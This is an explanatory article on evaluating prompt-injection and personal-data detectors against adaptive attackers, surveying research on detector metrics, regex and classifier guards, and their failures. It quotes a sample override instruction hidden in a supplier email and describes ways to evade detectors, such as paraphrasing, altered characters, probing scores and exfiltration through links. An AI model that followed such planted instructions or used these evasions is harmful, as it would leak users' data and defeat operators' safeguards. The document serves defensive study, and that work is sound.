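# How well prompt injection and personal-data detectors withstand adaptive attackers

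## Detectors, scores and adaptive attackers

A prompt injection detector is a program that checks text entering a language model for planted instructions. A personal-data detector checks text for names, account numbers, addresses and other information about identifiable people, either before the text reaches the model or before the model's answer leaves the application. Developers use both in chatbots, search assistants and agents (applications in which the model can also take actions such as sending mail, editing files or running code). Vendors sell the detectors as filters, guardrails, guard models or shields. The protected model is the one whose input or output the detector checks.

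Prompt injection detectors and personal-data detectors can both score well on collections of known attacks and known personal data. But attackers can use inputs that aren't in those collections, reword them, test them in advance and try again if they fail. Most of the debate about how useful detectors are concerns how well they work against attackers who adapt in this way.

### Instructions inside data

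Suppose an application sorts customer comments into positive, negative and neutral. For each comment, it joins the developer's sorting instruction and the comment into a single text, the prompt, and sends it to a model. If a gloomy comment about a product launch ends with a request for the word for a group of crows, the right output is "negative". *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) shows the outputs of nine models for this comment, and four of them supplied the word, "murder".

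The request about crows is a direct prompt injection if the user typed it, and an indirect one if it was in a review that the application fetched from a website and the user never saw. That request is harmless, but a request to forward the user's mail might do damage, and how much depends on what the application allows the model to do.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Willison, the developer who popularised it, explains it in his long-running series of posts *Prompt injection* (2025) as an analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In 2023, *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake, Endres and colleagues, described the indirect form. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model retrieves web pages or reads email, a stranger can send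 it text without using the application. The stranger can publish a page for a search to find, email an automated assistant, or get the user to copy and paste the text. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never interprets that text as a command. Language models have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that operation treats some tokens as commands and others as data. Developers can add markers and warnings, but these are just more tokens. He concludes that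 prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

Zverev and colleagues turned the missing boundary into something one can measure. They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Given a task *s*, some data *d* and a probe *x* (the crow question, say), they compare what the model produces when the probe sits among the data with what it produces when the probe sits among the instructions:

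$$\operatorname{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\;\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far apart the two output distributions are, and the expectation averages over triples drawn from a distribution *p*. A model that simply concatenates its two inputs scores zero, because it cannot distinguish the two positions. This quantity cannot be computed exactly for a real model, so the team used telltale words. Among the cases where "murder" appears when the crow question is an instruction, they measured the share in which it does not appear when the question is data.

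On 9,160 such cases, with no special precautions in the prompt, the nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. GPT-4 rose from 20.8% to 95.3% with the best prompt the team found, though it still answered hundreds of probes that it should have treated as data. GPT-4 had also helped write the test set, which may have inflated its scores. Further training raised the seven open models to an average of 95.5%, but the rate at which they correctly answered probes that were legitimate instructions fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

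Those percentages are out of date because the models have long been superseded. Newer models resist ordinary injections far better. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested a standard injection hidden in a web page, and most of the models followed it in 0 to 2% of runs. The researchers doubt that the models resist for the right reason. A model might identify the text as coming from a web page and therefore having no authority, or it might identify a familiar attack. Only the first ability would carry over to new attacks.

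Researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activations. The training texts were identical passages wrapped in different role markers, the tags that separate the user's words from the model's own reasoning or a tool's output, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening. With correct markers, the probes gave the passages of model reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers. The results therefore depended on how the text sounded and hardly at all on the markers. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks that the probes found most confusable with a trusted role succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 2% for the least confusable. The difference is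 large, but it is a correlation and does not establish that role confusion caused the attacks to succeed.

Some researchers want to build the boundary into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) of everything in the data position, so that the same word enters the model in one form as an instruction and in another as data. Models modified this way got better separation scores without special safety training, but they still fall short of the guarantee that a parameterised query gives. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most developers who rent a model over the internet do not have. Detectors need no such access, which largely explains their popularity.

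People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to produce what its developer forbids. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if the prompt combines trusted and untrusted text. Jailbreaking works against the developer's rules, whereas an indirect injection typically makes the application act against its own user. The two overlap because many applications state their rules in a prompt that a direct injection can override.

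Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may block an elaborate plea for a napalm recipe but miss a prompt injection, such as a polite sentence asking the assistant to forward some sales figures. The same sentence is an ordinary request if it comes from the user but an attack if it comes from an incoming email, so a detector that receives only the text lacks the information it needs to classify it.

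### Personal data, and where detectors sit

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Engineers more often speak of personally identifiable information (PII), by which they mean items a program can search for, such as names, phone numbers, card numbers and email addresses. The legal definition is much broader. For example, it covers "the harbour pilot who resigned after the ferry accident", a phrase that contains none of these items but describes someone people in the town could identify.

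An application can run detectors at several points, including on the user's input and on the material the application fetches. On the user's input, an injection detector looks for direct injections, while a personal-data detector looks for things the user should not be sending, such as a customer's file pasted into an outside service. Fetched material includes retrieved documents, web pages, and results from tools such as a calendar or a search engine. Indirect injections arrive in this material, and Greshake and colleagues observed in 2023 that some systems that filtered the user's input did not filter fetched material.

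The last place a detector can catch personal data before it leaves is the model's output. Willison describes attacks in which an injected instruction makes the model encode private information in a web link. By then the injection detector has already failed, and the personal-data detector receives a string that no longer resembles an address or a name.

### From a score to a decision

Most detectors produce a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to contain a prompt injection or personal data. If the score meets or exceeds a threshold, the application blocks the text, redacts part of it or sends it to a person for review. The detection rate (also called recall or true-positive rate) is the share of real attacks or personal-data items that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags.

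In a toy example, three attacks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and three harmless texts score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three attacks and wrongly flags one harmless text. Raising it to 0.7 removes the false alarm without missing any more attacks. Catching the last attack would mean lowering the threshold to 0.1, which would also flag two of the three harmless texts. An attack that scores near zero, as this one nearly does, is a confident miss, and no threshold practical for a working application will catch it.

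Whether a text is harmless can depend on who or what is reading it. Willison describes a demonstration chatbot that began to answer as a witty gerbil after retrieving the release notes of one of his programs, which quoted a gerbil prompt as a usage example. Nobody had attacked the chatbot. A detector should have flagged the release notes for the chatbot, but not for someone who wanted to read about the software.

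AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, with ties counting half. In the toy case, the attack scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random guessing would give 0.5. Because AUROC covers every threshold, it counts performance at false-positive rates that no application would tolerate. It also assumes that attacks are chosen at random, but an attacker picks the text on purpose.

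AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so cubing every score would leave it unchanged. Cubing would ruin the calibration of a calibrated detector, whose scores match the actual frequency of attacks, so that about 80% of texts scored 0.8 are attacks. Calibration also depends on how common attacks are. If a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the texts are attacks, a score of 0.9 means the odds are nine to one that a text is an attack. In a stream where one text in 10,000 is an attack, the same score means the odds are roughly 1,100 to one that it is not.

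The rarity of attacks also affects what share of alarms are real. Suppose that an application processes 100,000 documents, 10 of which are malicious. The detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, which seem like good rates.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

The detector raises nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each will need more than thirty hours to find the nine attacks, and the detector will still have missed the tenth. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or roughly one harmless text in 11,000. The result depends heavily on how rare attacks are. If 1,000 documents were malicious instead of 10, nearly half the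 alarms from the same detector would be real. Few operators know how common attacks are among the documents they process. Developers who tire of false alarms raise the threshold, which makes the detector miss more attacks.

### What the attacker can see, and how often they can try

All of these rates describe a fixed set of texts. A static attack is a text written before anyone knew which defence it would face. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and revises the attack to get past it. How dangerous such an attacker is depends on their access, knowledge and number of tries.

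*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker access, which apply directly to detectors. With full access, the attacker has the detector's internals and can calculate which changes will lower a text's score. Anyone has this access to a detector that its maker has published for download. At the second level, the attacker can submit texts and see only their scores. The scores are still very useful, because a fall from 0.97 to 0.91 shows that a revision helped even though the detector still blocked the text. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only whether the text was blocked and has to search with much less guidance.

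Attackers also differ in how much they know about the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), a paper on image classifiers, distinguishes an adversary who is unaware that a detector exists, one who knows what kind of detector it is and how it was trained but does not have the trained detector itself, and one who knows everything, including its parameters. A test on a fixed list of old injections simulates the unaware adversary, who is the easiest of the three to beat and probably the least interesting to somebody deciding whether to buy a detector.

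Like an adversary with complete knowledge, someone writing a prompt injection must fool two systems with one input. The text has to evade the detector and still make the protected model do what the attacker wants. Rewording it to evade the detector can make it less effective against the model. The attack success rate is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal despite the defence. It is therefore not the same as the share of attacks that the detector misses.

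If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that 50 in a row fail is $0.95^{50}$, or about 0.08, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. Fourteen attempts are enough for better than even odds. Willison's verdict that 99% is a failing grade in security rests on the same arithmetic. At 1% per attempt, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance and about 300 for a 95% chance. A success rate therefore means little unless readers know what was counted. The same experiment yields 5% if the researcher counts attempts and 92% if the researcher counts cases in which any of 50 attempts worked.

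Repeated tries are not really independent, and assuming they are can make the estimate too high or too low. A detector that always gives the same text the same score will block the fiftieth copy of an attack if it blocked the first, and near-copies tend to fail together. The 5% may also be an average over very different targets. If one application in twenty lets everything through and the rest let nothing through, 50 tries against a single application succeed 5% of the time, no more often than one try. Any such variation between targets pulls the average below 92%. Defenders can also react. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their attacks, and advises operators to log failed tool calls so that they notice this.

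However, the success rate of an attacker who learns from each refusal does not stay at 5%. The thirtieth try can be much more likely to succeed than the first, in which case 92% is too low. Someone who plants text on a web page may get no feedback from the target, but can practise on the detector beforehand if it is available to download or rent.

Researchers disagree about how much effort to allow the attacker. Nasr and colleagues allow a great deal. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design, and they say they study whether a defence can fail, not how much work it takes to make it fail. That is the right question for a vendor who claims to stop injections. An operator may reasonably care about the work as well, because some attackers will give up if an attack takes days of computing instead of a one-line email.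 Reports of attack success rates should therefore include how much access and effort the attacker was allowed.

### The two opponents of a personal-data detector

An injection detector faces one kind of opponent, but a personal-data detector faces two, with different goals. The first tries to get data past the detector. This could be an employee smuggling out a customer list, or an attacker who has taken over the model through an injection and needs its answer to go out unredacted. This opponent disguises the data, and the points above about access and number of tries also apply. Success is measured by the share of items the detector misses.

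The other opponent starts from the redacted text and tries to establish who it is about, which is called re-identification. This can succeed even when the detector has found every name and number, because the remaining details, like the harbour pilot's resignation, can identify someone even though the detector had no reason to remove them. The opponent never needs to query the detector. They need only the text and some outside knowledge, such as a newspaper archive, and they can work unobserved for as long as they like. A high detection rate therefore matters much less here, and the better measure is how many people the opponent can identify. Redacting more aggressively hinders both opponents but makes the text less useful.

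### Where adaptive testing comes from

The practice of testing defences against attackers who know them developed in research on adversarial examples. These are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner showed that ten methods for detecting adversarial images all failed once the attacker took the detector into account. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defined an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, making full use of that knowledge. If the defenders then change the defence, the attacker has to start again from the new version.

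The same paper recommends scoring a defence by the best attack on each input rather than by the average attack. If three attacks each beat a defence on 20% of the test inputs, and they succeed on entirely different inputs, the defence fails on 60% of them. Reporting each attack separately would show a failure rate of only 20%.

Defenders took up the advice, with mixed results. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences that their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. The developers had not tried hard enough or had not tailored their attacks to the defence, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automatic procedure can replace that tailoring. Only a successful attack settles whether a defence can be broken, because a failed one may just mean that the tester was weak.

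Some image defences have survived adaptive attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists training on adversarial examples, which reduces accuracy on ordinary images and scales poorly, and methods with mathematical guarantees, which typically cover only changes so small that an attacker can make larger ones without a person noticing. These guarantees are hard to carry over to prompt injection, because the attacker can use any wording that works and doesn't have to stay close to an original text.

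Nasr and colleagues argue that most defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections for language models have been tested only against fixed lists of old attacks, or generic search methods that nobody adjusted to the defence. They consider this worse than the state of image research a decade earlier. The automated methods that reliably break image classifiers work poorly on text, and patient, imaginative people still routinely do better, so a convincing test needs human attackers as well as programs. When the team adapted its attacks to twelve recent defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

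## Rules and small classifiers for prompt injection

A supplier's email confirming a delivery date might also contain a sentence telling the recipient's AI assistant to ignore its previous instructions and forward the latest invoices. A detector that checks the email before it reaches the assistant's model usually either compares the text with a list of suspicious patterns or runs a small language model trained to separate attacks from harmless text. Some products do both.

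Several of these tools have similar names. The lower-case prompt-shield is an open-source library by an independent researcher, Munirathinam, who describes it in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). PromptShield is a benchmark and a classifier that Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues introduced in *PromptShield* (2025). Prompt Guard is Meta's family of small classifiers, and Prompt Shields is a commercial service from Microsoft.

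### Matching patterns

The core of prompt-shield is 26 detectors that use regular expressions, which are search patterns that match a family of strings, such as "ignore" followed within a few words by "instructions". Different detectors cover different attacks, including attempts to override instructions, extract the developer's prompt or misuse tools. The third sentence of the supplier's email would match an override pattern and perhaps one for leaking data.

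Each detector that fires returns a confidence score. The library takes the highest score and adds a bonus when several detectors fire. Munirathinam himself criticises this rule because it ignores how reliable each detector has been and counts the same evidence twice when two patterns match the same words. He would like to weight detectors by their past accuracy but has not built that yet. The threshold in his tests was 0.7, but he also counted a text as detected if the library flagged it without blocking it or gave it an overall risk score of at least 0.5. An application that acts only on blocks would catch fewer attacks and raise fewer false alarms than he reports.

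Patterns miss attacks that use different words. To catch some of these, Munirathinam adapted the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find related stretches in two DNA or protein sequences despite mutations. His version compares a text with 187 known attack phrases. It adds 3 points for an identical word and 2 for a listed synonym, and subtracts 1 for a mismatch or an extra word. For example, when "disregard all of the previous instructions" is compared with the known phrase "ignore all previous instructions", it gets 2 points for the synonym and 9 for the three identical words, and loses 2 for the two extra words, for a total of 9. A perfect match would score 12, so the normalised score is 0.75 (if the library divides by the perfect score), above the threshold of 0.6 for this technique. The method depends on 15 hand-made groups of synonyms, and in a small test by Munirathinam,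 every attack written with knowledge of those groups evaded it.

The library's other additions look for evidence beyond individual phrases. One borrows from the study of authorship to detect changes in writing style, since someone who plants a sentence in an email may write differently from the original author. The detector divides a document into overlapping windows of 50 tokens, measures nine features in each, such as sentence length and the share of capital letters, and reports a problem if neighbouring windows differ too much. It ignores texts under 100 tokens, so it would probably skip the supplier's short email.

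An optional tracker counters probing. Someone testing many variants of an attack will produce a run of scores just under the threshold, so the tracker lowers the threshold for any source with such a run. In a demonstration, ten texts scoring 0.65 passed, then the library blocked an eleventh from the same source that scored only 0.63. The tracker cannot help against attackers who practise on their own copy of the library, which is free to download.

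The library can also offer an agent decoy tools, with names that suggest an administrator's console or a dump of secret keys. No legitimate task needs these tools, so if the agent calls one, an injection has almost certainly succeeded. The detector that catches these calls also flags any text that mentions a decoy's name, with a confidence of 0.95, so it would flag the library's own documentation.

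Munirathinam ran all the tests of prompt-shield himself. The table gives his results for the patterns alone and with sequence alignment added.

| Test set | Attacks caught, patterns only | Attacks caught, with alignment | Harmless texts flagged, patterns only | Harmless texts flagged, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 1 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| LLMail-Inject | 978 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 | none in the set | none in the set |
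| AgentDojo | 17 of 35 | 18 of 35 | 11 of 97 | 14 of 97 |
| AgentHarm | 44 of 176 | 44 of 176 | 56 of 176 | 56 of 176 |
| NotInject | none in the set | none in the set | 3 of 339 | 13 of 339 |
| His own synthetic documents | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The same patterns caught 98% of the attacks in one public collection, LLMail-Inject, and under 2% in another, deepset. Most of the LLMail-Inject attacks contain the override phrases that the patterns target, whereas the deepset attacks are mostly paraphrases. AgentHarm measures whether agents carry out harmful tasks, so the detection rate on it is weak evidence of how well the patterns detect injection. The false alarms on AgentHarm matter more, because the patterns flagged nearly a third of the harmless requests, many of which presumably used system administration vocabulary.

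The perfect score on the synthetic documents is weak evidence of how well the detectors work, because Munirathinam wrote the documents knowing what his detectors measure and put the planted sentences in all capitals. He later built 50 business documents from templates, 30 of them with planted sentences in the same calm tone as the surrounding text. The authorship detector, which had raised the score on the first set to 30 out of 30, caught none of these 30 and flagged two of the 20 harmless documents. The patterns, alignment and authorship detector together caught 22 of the 30. They found every attempt to exfiltrate data but only one of six attempts to extract the system prompt, probably because these prompt-extraction attempts read like ordinary requests from an auditor or operator.

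He also ran the patterns alone on 8,276 attacks from three academic collections, none of which he had used to design them. They caught 64% of the attacks in one collection, 55% in another and 85% in the third. Detection varied more by type of attack than by collection. It averaged about 92% for explicit overrides and 99% for data theft, but about 37% for subtle indirect injections, in which the planted sentence resembles a normal request. If the supplier's email had politely asked the assistant to forward the latest invoices, without mentioning earlier instructions, an override pattern would have had little to match.

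Munirathinam tested only one set of patterns, with the library's classifier and newer techniques switched off. His results therefore don't support his conclusion that any check on the input has a structural ceiling of roughly 35 to 45% on such attacks. Results for individual tests of this type also ranged from 12% to 75%. Some limit is likely, because the text alone doesn't show who is entitled to the invoices, but these tests don't establish what it is.

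### From tokens to a score

Classifiers learn from examples instead of using a list of phrases. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the model card of the larger model in the Prompt Guard 2 series, describes a typical design. A tokenizer first splits the email into tokens. An encoder, in this case a multilingual version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, turns each token into a list of numbers and then revises those numbers layer by layer, using the tokens on both sides. "Ignore" in "ignore the noise from the fan" therefore ends up with a different representation from "ignore" in the supplier's email. Unlike a chatbot, the encoder writes no text. Its last layer produces two numbers, called logits, one for the label "malicious" ($z_m$) and one for "benign" ($z_b$). The softmax function converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

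$$p(\text{malicious}) = \frac{e^{z_m}}{e^{z_m}+e^{z_b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_m-z_b)}}$$

Logits of 2 and −1 give a score of about 0.95. Meta's sample code picks the label with the larger logit, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. In Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and a blunt override followed by a dangerous request scores 1.000, but most difficult texts resemble neither example.

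The sample code in Meta's *Model Card* for the first Prompt Guard also lets developers set a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. With two labels, a temperature of 3 would reduce the 0.95 in the example to 0.73. The texts' ranking by score stays the same, so changing the temperature cannot help the detector separate attacks from harmless texts.

The encoder accepts at most 512 tokens, roughly a page of English. Meta advises developers to split longer texts and scan the parts in parallel. If a cut falls in the middle of a planted sentence, each half may look harmless, so it makes sense to overlap the parts. Splitting also raises the chance of a false alarm. A harmless report of 10,000 tokens makes about 20 parts. If each part has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one is $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. An application that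 reads long documents can therefore have a much higher false-positive rate than the one measured on short texts.

Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on public collections of web text, ordinary prompts, injections and jailbreaks, and on synthetic injections and attacks that testers had used on earlier versions. The training penalises both wrong labels and extremely confident predictions on harmless examples. Without the second penalty, a model can become overconfident on the harmless texts in its training data and perform poorly on unfamiliar ones.

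The first Prompt Guard had separate labels for injections and jailbreaks, and the "injection" label was supposed to cover any text that might make a model follow unintended instructions. Meta found this too broad to be useful. Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt is dangerous or likely to work. Meta therefore did not design it to catch a polite request to forward invoices.

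The security company Protect AI also fine-tuned a DeBERTa encoder on a large collection of prompt injections and published it for download. The second version has 184 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and is small enough to check every message an application handles. LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit that scans prompts and answers, can use it as its injection scanner.

### False alarms and the choice of threshold

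Jacob and colleagues built PromptShield because they thought existing detectors raised far too many false alarms for traffic in which attacks are rare. The problem is worse for a company that runs a detector on everything sent to its models, because that includes ordinary chats. They treat these chats as harmless by definition, since users are unlikely to inject instructions against themselves. They focused on indirect injection and excluded jailbreaks. They first choose a tolerable false-positive rate, between 0.05% and 1%, and then find the threshold that produces it.

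A test reported in January 2025 ran the first Prompt Guard, which Meta has since replaced, on about 24,000 texts. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of the attacks and flagged 2.9% of the harmless texts. In a stream of 100,000 documents of which ten are malicious, those rates would mean about 2,900 false alarms and two or three attacks caught. Raising the threshold helped little because many harmless texts scored almost 1. At 0.999, the detector still flagged 1.8% of harmless texts. Reducing that to 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, at which it caught only 12.8% of the attacks.

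Meta had reported that the same model caught 71% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Part of the gap may come from the labels. When Jacob and colleagues tried the model by hand, it classified "hello!" as an injection. The model's developers told them that its "jailbreak" label was closer to what Jacob's team meant by prompt injection, so the team used that label. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the choice of texts, which can affect all figures of this kind.

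The team built its own detector by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters, on 20,000 examples to answer 1 for an injection and 0 otherwise. It caught 94.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 65.3% at a rate of 0.1%. A version built on a DeBERTa encoder the size of Protect AI's caught 43.2% at the 1% rate, about twice as many as the best rival. Both the training data and the size of the model seem to matter, though running a model with eight billion parameters on every message takes a lot of compute.

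The comparison favours PromptShield because its training and test attacks came largely from the same four templates, with different linking phrases, and the rival detectors had no such preparation. The researchers also set the thresholds on the test data, which they say they should not have done, and left out computer-optimised attacks.

Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5% of jailbreaks in a private collection at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 21.2% for the first version of Prompt Guard. Outsiders cannot check these results because the benchmark is private, and Meta warns that attackers may still develop attacks designed to evade the model.

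The first version's AUROC on the same private test was 0.987, which shows how misleading the metric can be. AUROC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate, and the part of the curve below a false-positive rate of 1% contributes at most 0.01 to that area. A detector that catches 21.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and every attack at any higher rate can have an AUROC as high as $0.01 \times 0.212 + 0.99 \times 1$, or about 0.992. It would still miss nearly four in five attacks at the threshold an operator would want.

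Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found the same pattern in detectors they trained and then tested on several unfamiliar collections. On a collection with 1,993 attacks and as many harmless texts, a fine-tuned encoder had an AUROC of 0.84 but caught only 10% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. On another collection, a simple model based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught 23% at the same rate. One of their combined detectors had an AUROC of 0.91 on familiar data but caught nothing at the 1% rate. This last result is less alarming than it sounds because the familiar set contained just 40 harmless texts, so a single one with a very high score was enough to cause the failure.

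Akinrele and Gowda suspect that these detectors fail at strict thresholds because of poor calibration, although they say they did not measure calibration. This can't be the whole explanation, since recalibrating scores normally doesn't change their order. The detectors fail because they rank a few harmless texts above most of the attacks.

### Harmless texts with suspicious words

The harmless texts that score highest often contain words typical of attacks. Such a text might be a support ticket about how to ignore a warning, or a manual's explanation of what a system prompt is. When a detector flags texts like these because of their trigger words, researchers call it over-defence. A classifier can learn to rely on "ignore" if the word is common in the attacks it trains on and rare in the harmless examples, because doing so reduces its training error.

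Li and Liu's NotInject test consists of 339 harmless texts containing trigger words such as "ignore" and "system". Akinrele and Gowda mixed these with 339 real attacks and ran Protect AI's detector on the mixture through LLM Guard. The detector caught no attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% and one at 5%. On a more conventional collection, it caught a third of the attacks at the 5% rate, more than the best of Akinrele and Gowda's own detectors. It evidently recognises ordinary injections reasonably well, but in the NotInject mixture it scores many harmless texts with trigger words at least as high as the attacks.

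NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that misses nearly every attack can still score well on it. The patterns in prompt-shield flagged three of its 339 texts, but they caught just one of 60 attacks from the deepset collection. Adding sequence alignment raised the number of attacks caught to 14 and the number of false alarms on NotInject to 13. One cause of the false alarms was a synonym group that treats "show" like "reveal", so the detector flagged a request to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration as an attempt to extract a secret prompt.

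Li and Liu also built a detector to reduce over-defence, first called InjecGuard and later PIGuard. (Munirathinam credits it to Protect AI, apparently by mistake.) It is another fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder, trained not to treat a text as malicious because of trigger words alone. In the PromptShield comparison, it caught 20.4% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 12.8% for the first Prompt Guard and 2.0% for the second version of Protect AI's detector, although its AUROC was lower than Prompt Guard's (0.77 against 0.87). At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Prompt Guard caught more attacks than PIGuard, 9.4% against 6.6%.

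Rules can also account for the context of a trigger word. Akinrele and Gowda wrote a set that adds points for signs of an attack and subtracts points if the text appears to discuss prompt injection or to come from a class or research project. An attacker could imitate that context, so the rules subtract nothing if the text also contains an explicit override or an attempt to evade filters. A security lecturer's notes will therefore still set off the detector if they quote a real override.

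### Altered characters and altered wording

People can read a word that contains a stray space or an unusual letter, and large language models often can too. But the altered word is a different string, so a regular expression may not match it. A tokenizer will also split it into different tokens, perhaps fragments that were rare in the classifier's training data. The classifier's score can then drop sharply even though the protected model still follows the instruction, and the classifier labels some altered attacks safe with high confidence.

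Text normalisation undoes some of these changes before the detector runs. Akinrele and Gowda's rules first convert the text to a standard Unicode form called NFKC, which replaces variants such as full-width letters with the usual ones. They then change capitals to lower case, delete zero-width characters, and reduce runs of spaces to a single space. Look-alike letters from different alphabets need a separate conversion table, because Unicode treats them as different letters. For Prompt Guard 2, Meta instead modified the tokenizer so that inserted spaces and broken-up words have less effect.

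Normalisation can also destroy evidence. Hidden characters are suspicious in a business email, and the authorship detector in prompt-shield relies partly on capital letters. Akinrele and Gowda kept punctuation and common words for the same reason when they prepared texts for their classifiers. A well-designed system would record what it removed, or check both the original and the cleaned text.

Repairing altered characters doesn't help when the attacker changes the wording, because a paraphrase is ordinary text. Synonym lists and training on varied examples cover some paraphrases, but neither can cover them all. In 2025, researchers from the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University tested six detectors and found that both altered characters and altered wording could get attacks past them.

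## What a confidence score is worth under attack

Many applications set two thresholds on a detector's score. They block texts that reach the higher one, pass those below the lower one, and send the rest to a person or to a slower, more capable model. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme of this kind that TypeSafe AI recommends for Jev, its model for answering yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The application passes a request if the probability of harm is under 0.35, blocks it at 0.70 or above, and sends anything in between to review.

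Reviewing only texts with mid-range scores keeps most traffic away from reviewers. This works if the detector's mistakes also score in the middle. An attack that scores 0.5 goes to a reviewer, but the application passes one that scores 0.02 because it looks like the harmless texts that make up most of the traffic. The value of the scheme therefore depends on the scores that missed attacks receive and on whether an attacker can influence those scores.

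### How low missed attacks score

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three downloadable detectors on five kinds of text. The detectors were the second version of Protect AI's and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. He set each detector's threshold at the score that only 1% of the 399 harmless texts in the deepset collection exceeded, then used the same threshold for the other collections. Operators who choose a threshold on a public test set and never revisit it do much the same. The thresholds were 0.028 for Protect AI's detector, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard and 0.021 for the smaller one. These are far below the usual 0.5, so a text scoring only 0.03 counted as caught.

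Biswas took the indirect injections from BIPIA, a public collection, and placed each one at the end of an email or a table. Some are meant to add a scam or misinformation to the model's answer. Others, which he calls hijacks, are meant to change the answer's form, for instance by making the model write in emoji or another language. He left out BIPIA's everyday requests, such as recommending a book, because a detector is arguably right to give those a low score.

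Each cell below gives the share of attacks missed, then the share of harmless texts flagged.

| Texts | Number of attacks | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (used to set the thresholds) | 263 | 55% / 1% | 53% / 1% | 84% / 1% |
| Jailbreaks | 396 | 14% / 1% | 1% / 17% | 8% / 20% |
| Indirect, harmful content | 60 | 65% / 40% | 22% / 15% | 90% / 3% |
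| Indirect, hijacks | 150 | 69% / 40% | 69% / 15% | 97% / 3% |
| NotInject (harmless texts with trigger words) | 0 | none / 46% | none / 19% | none / 13% |

All three detectors were good at catching jailbreaks but missed most of the hijacks. The 1% target for false alarms wasn't met either. Protect AI's detector flagged 40% of the harmless emails and tables, so an operator would probably have switched it off or raised the threshold long before an attack.

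Biswas then looked at the scores of the missed attacks. He defines severity as the mean of one minus the score over those attacks:

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}(1-p_i)$$

Severity is the mean of $1 - p_i$ over $M$, where $M$ is the set of missed attacks and $p_i$ is the score of attack $i$. If three missed attacks score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30, severity is the mean of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.70, or 0.89. In the experiment, severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector on every collection with at least ten misses, while the miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%. The smaller Prompt Guard missed far more attacks than the larger one, but their severity was about the same.

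The very low thresholds guarantee part of this result. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.004, severity cannot be less than 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the missed attacks scored below the thresholds by a factor of two to thirty on average.

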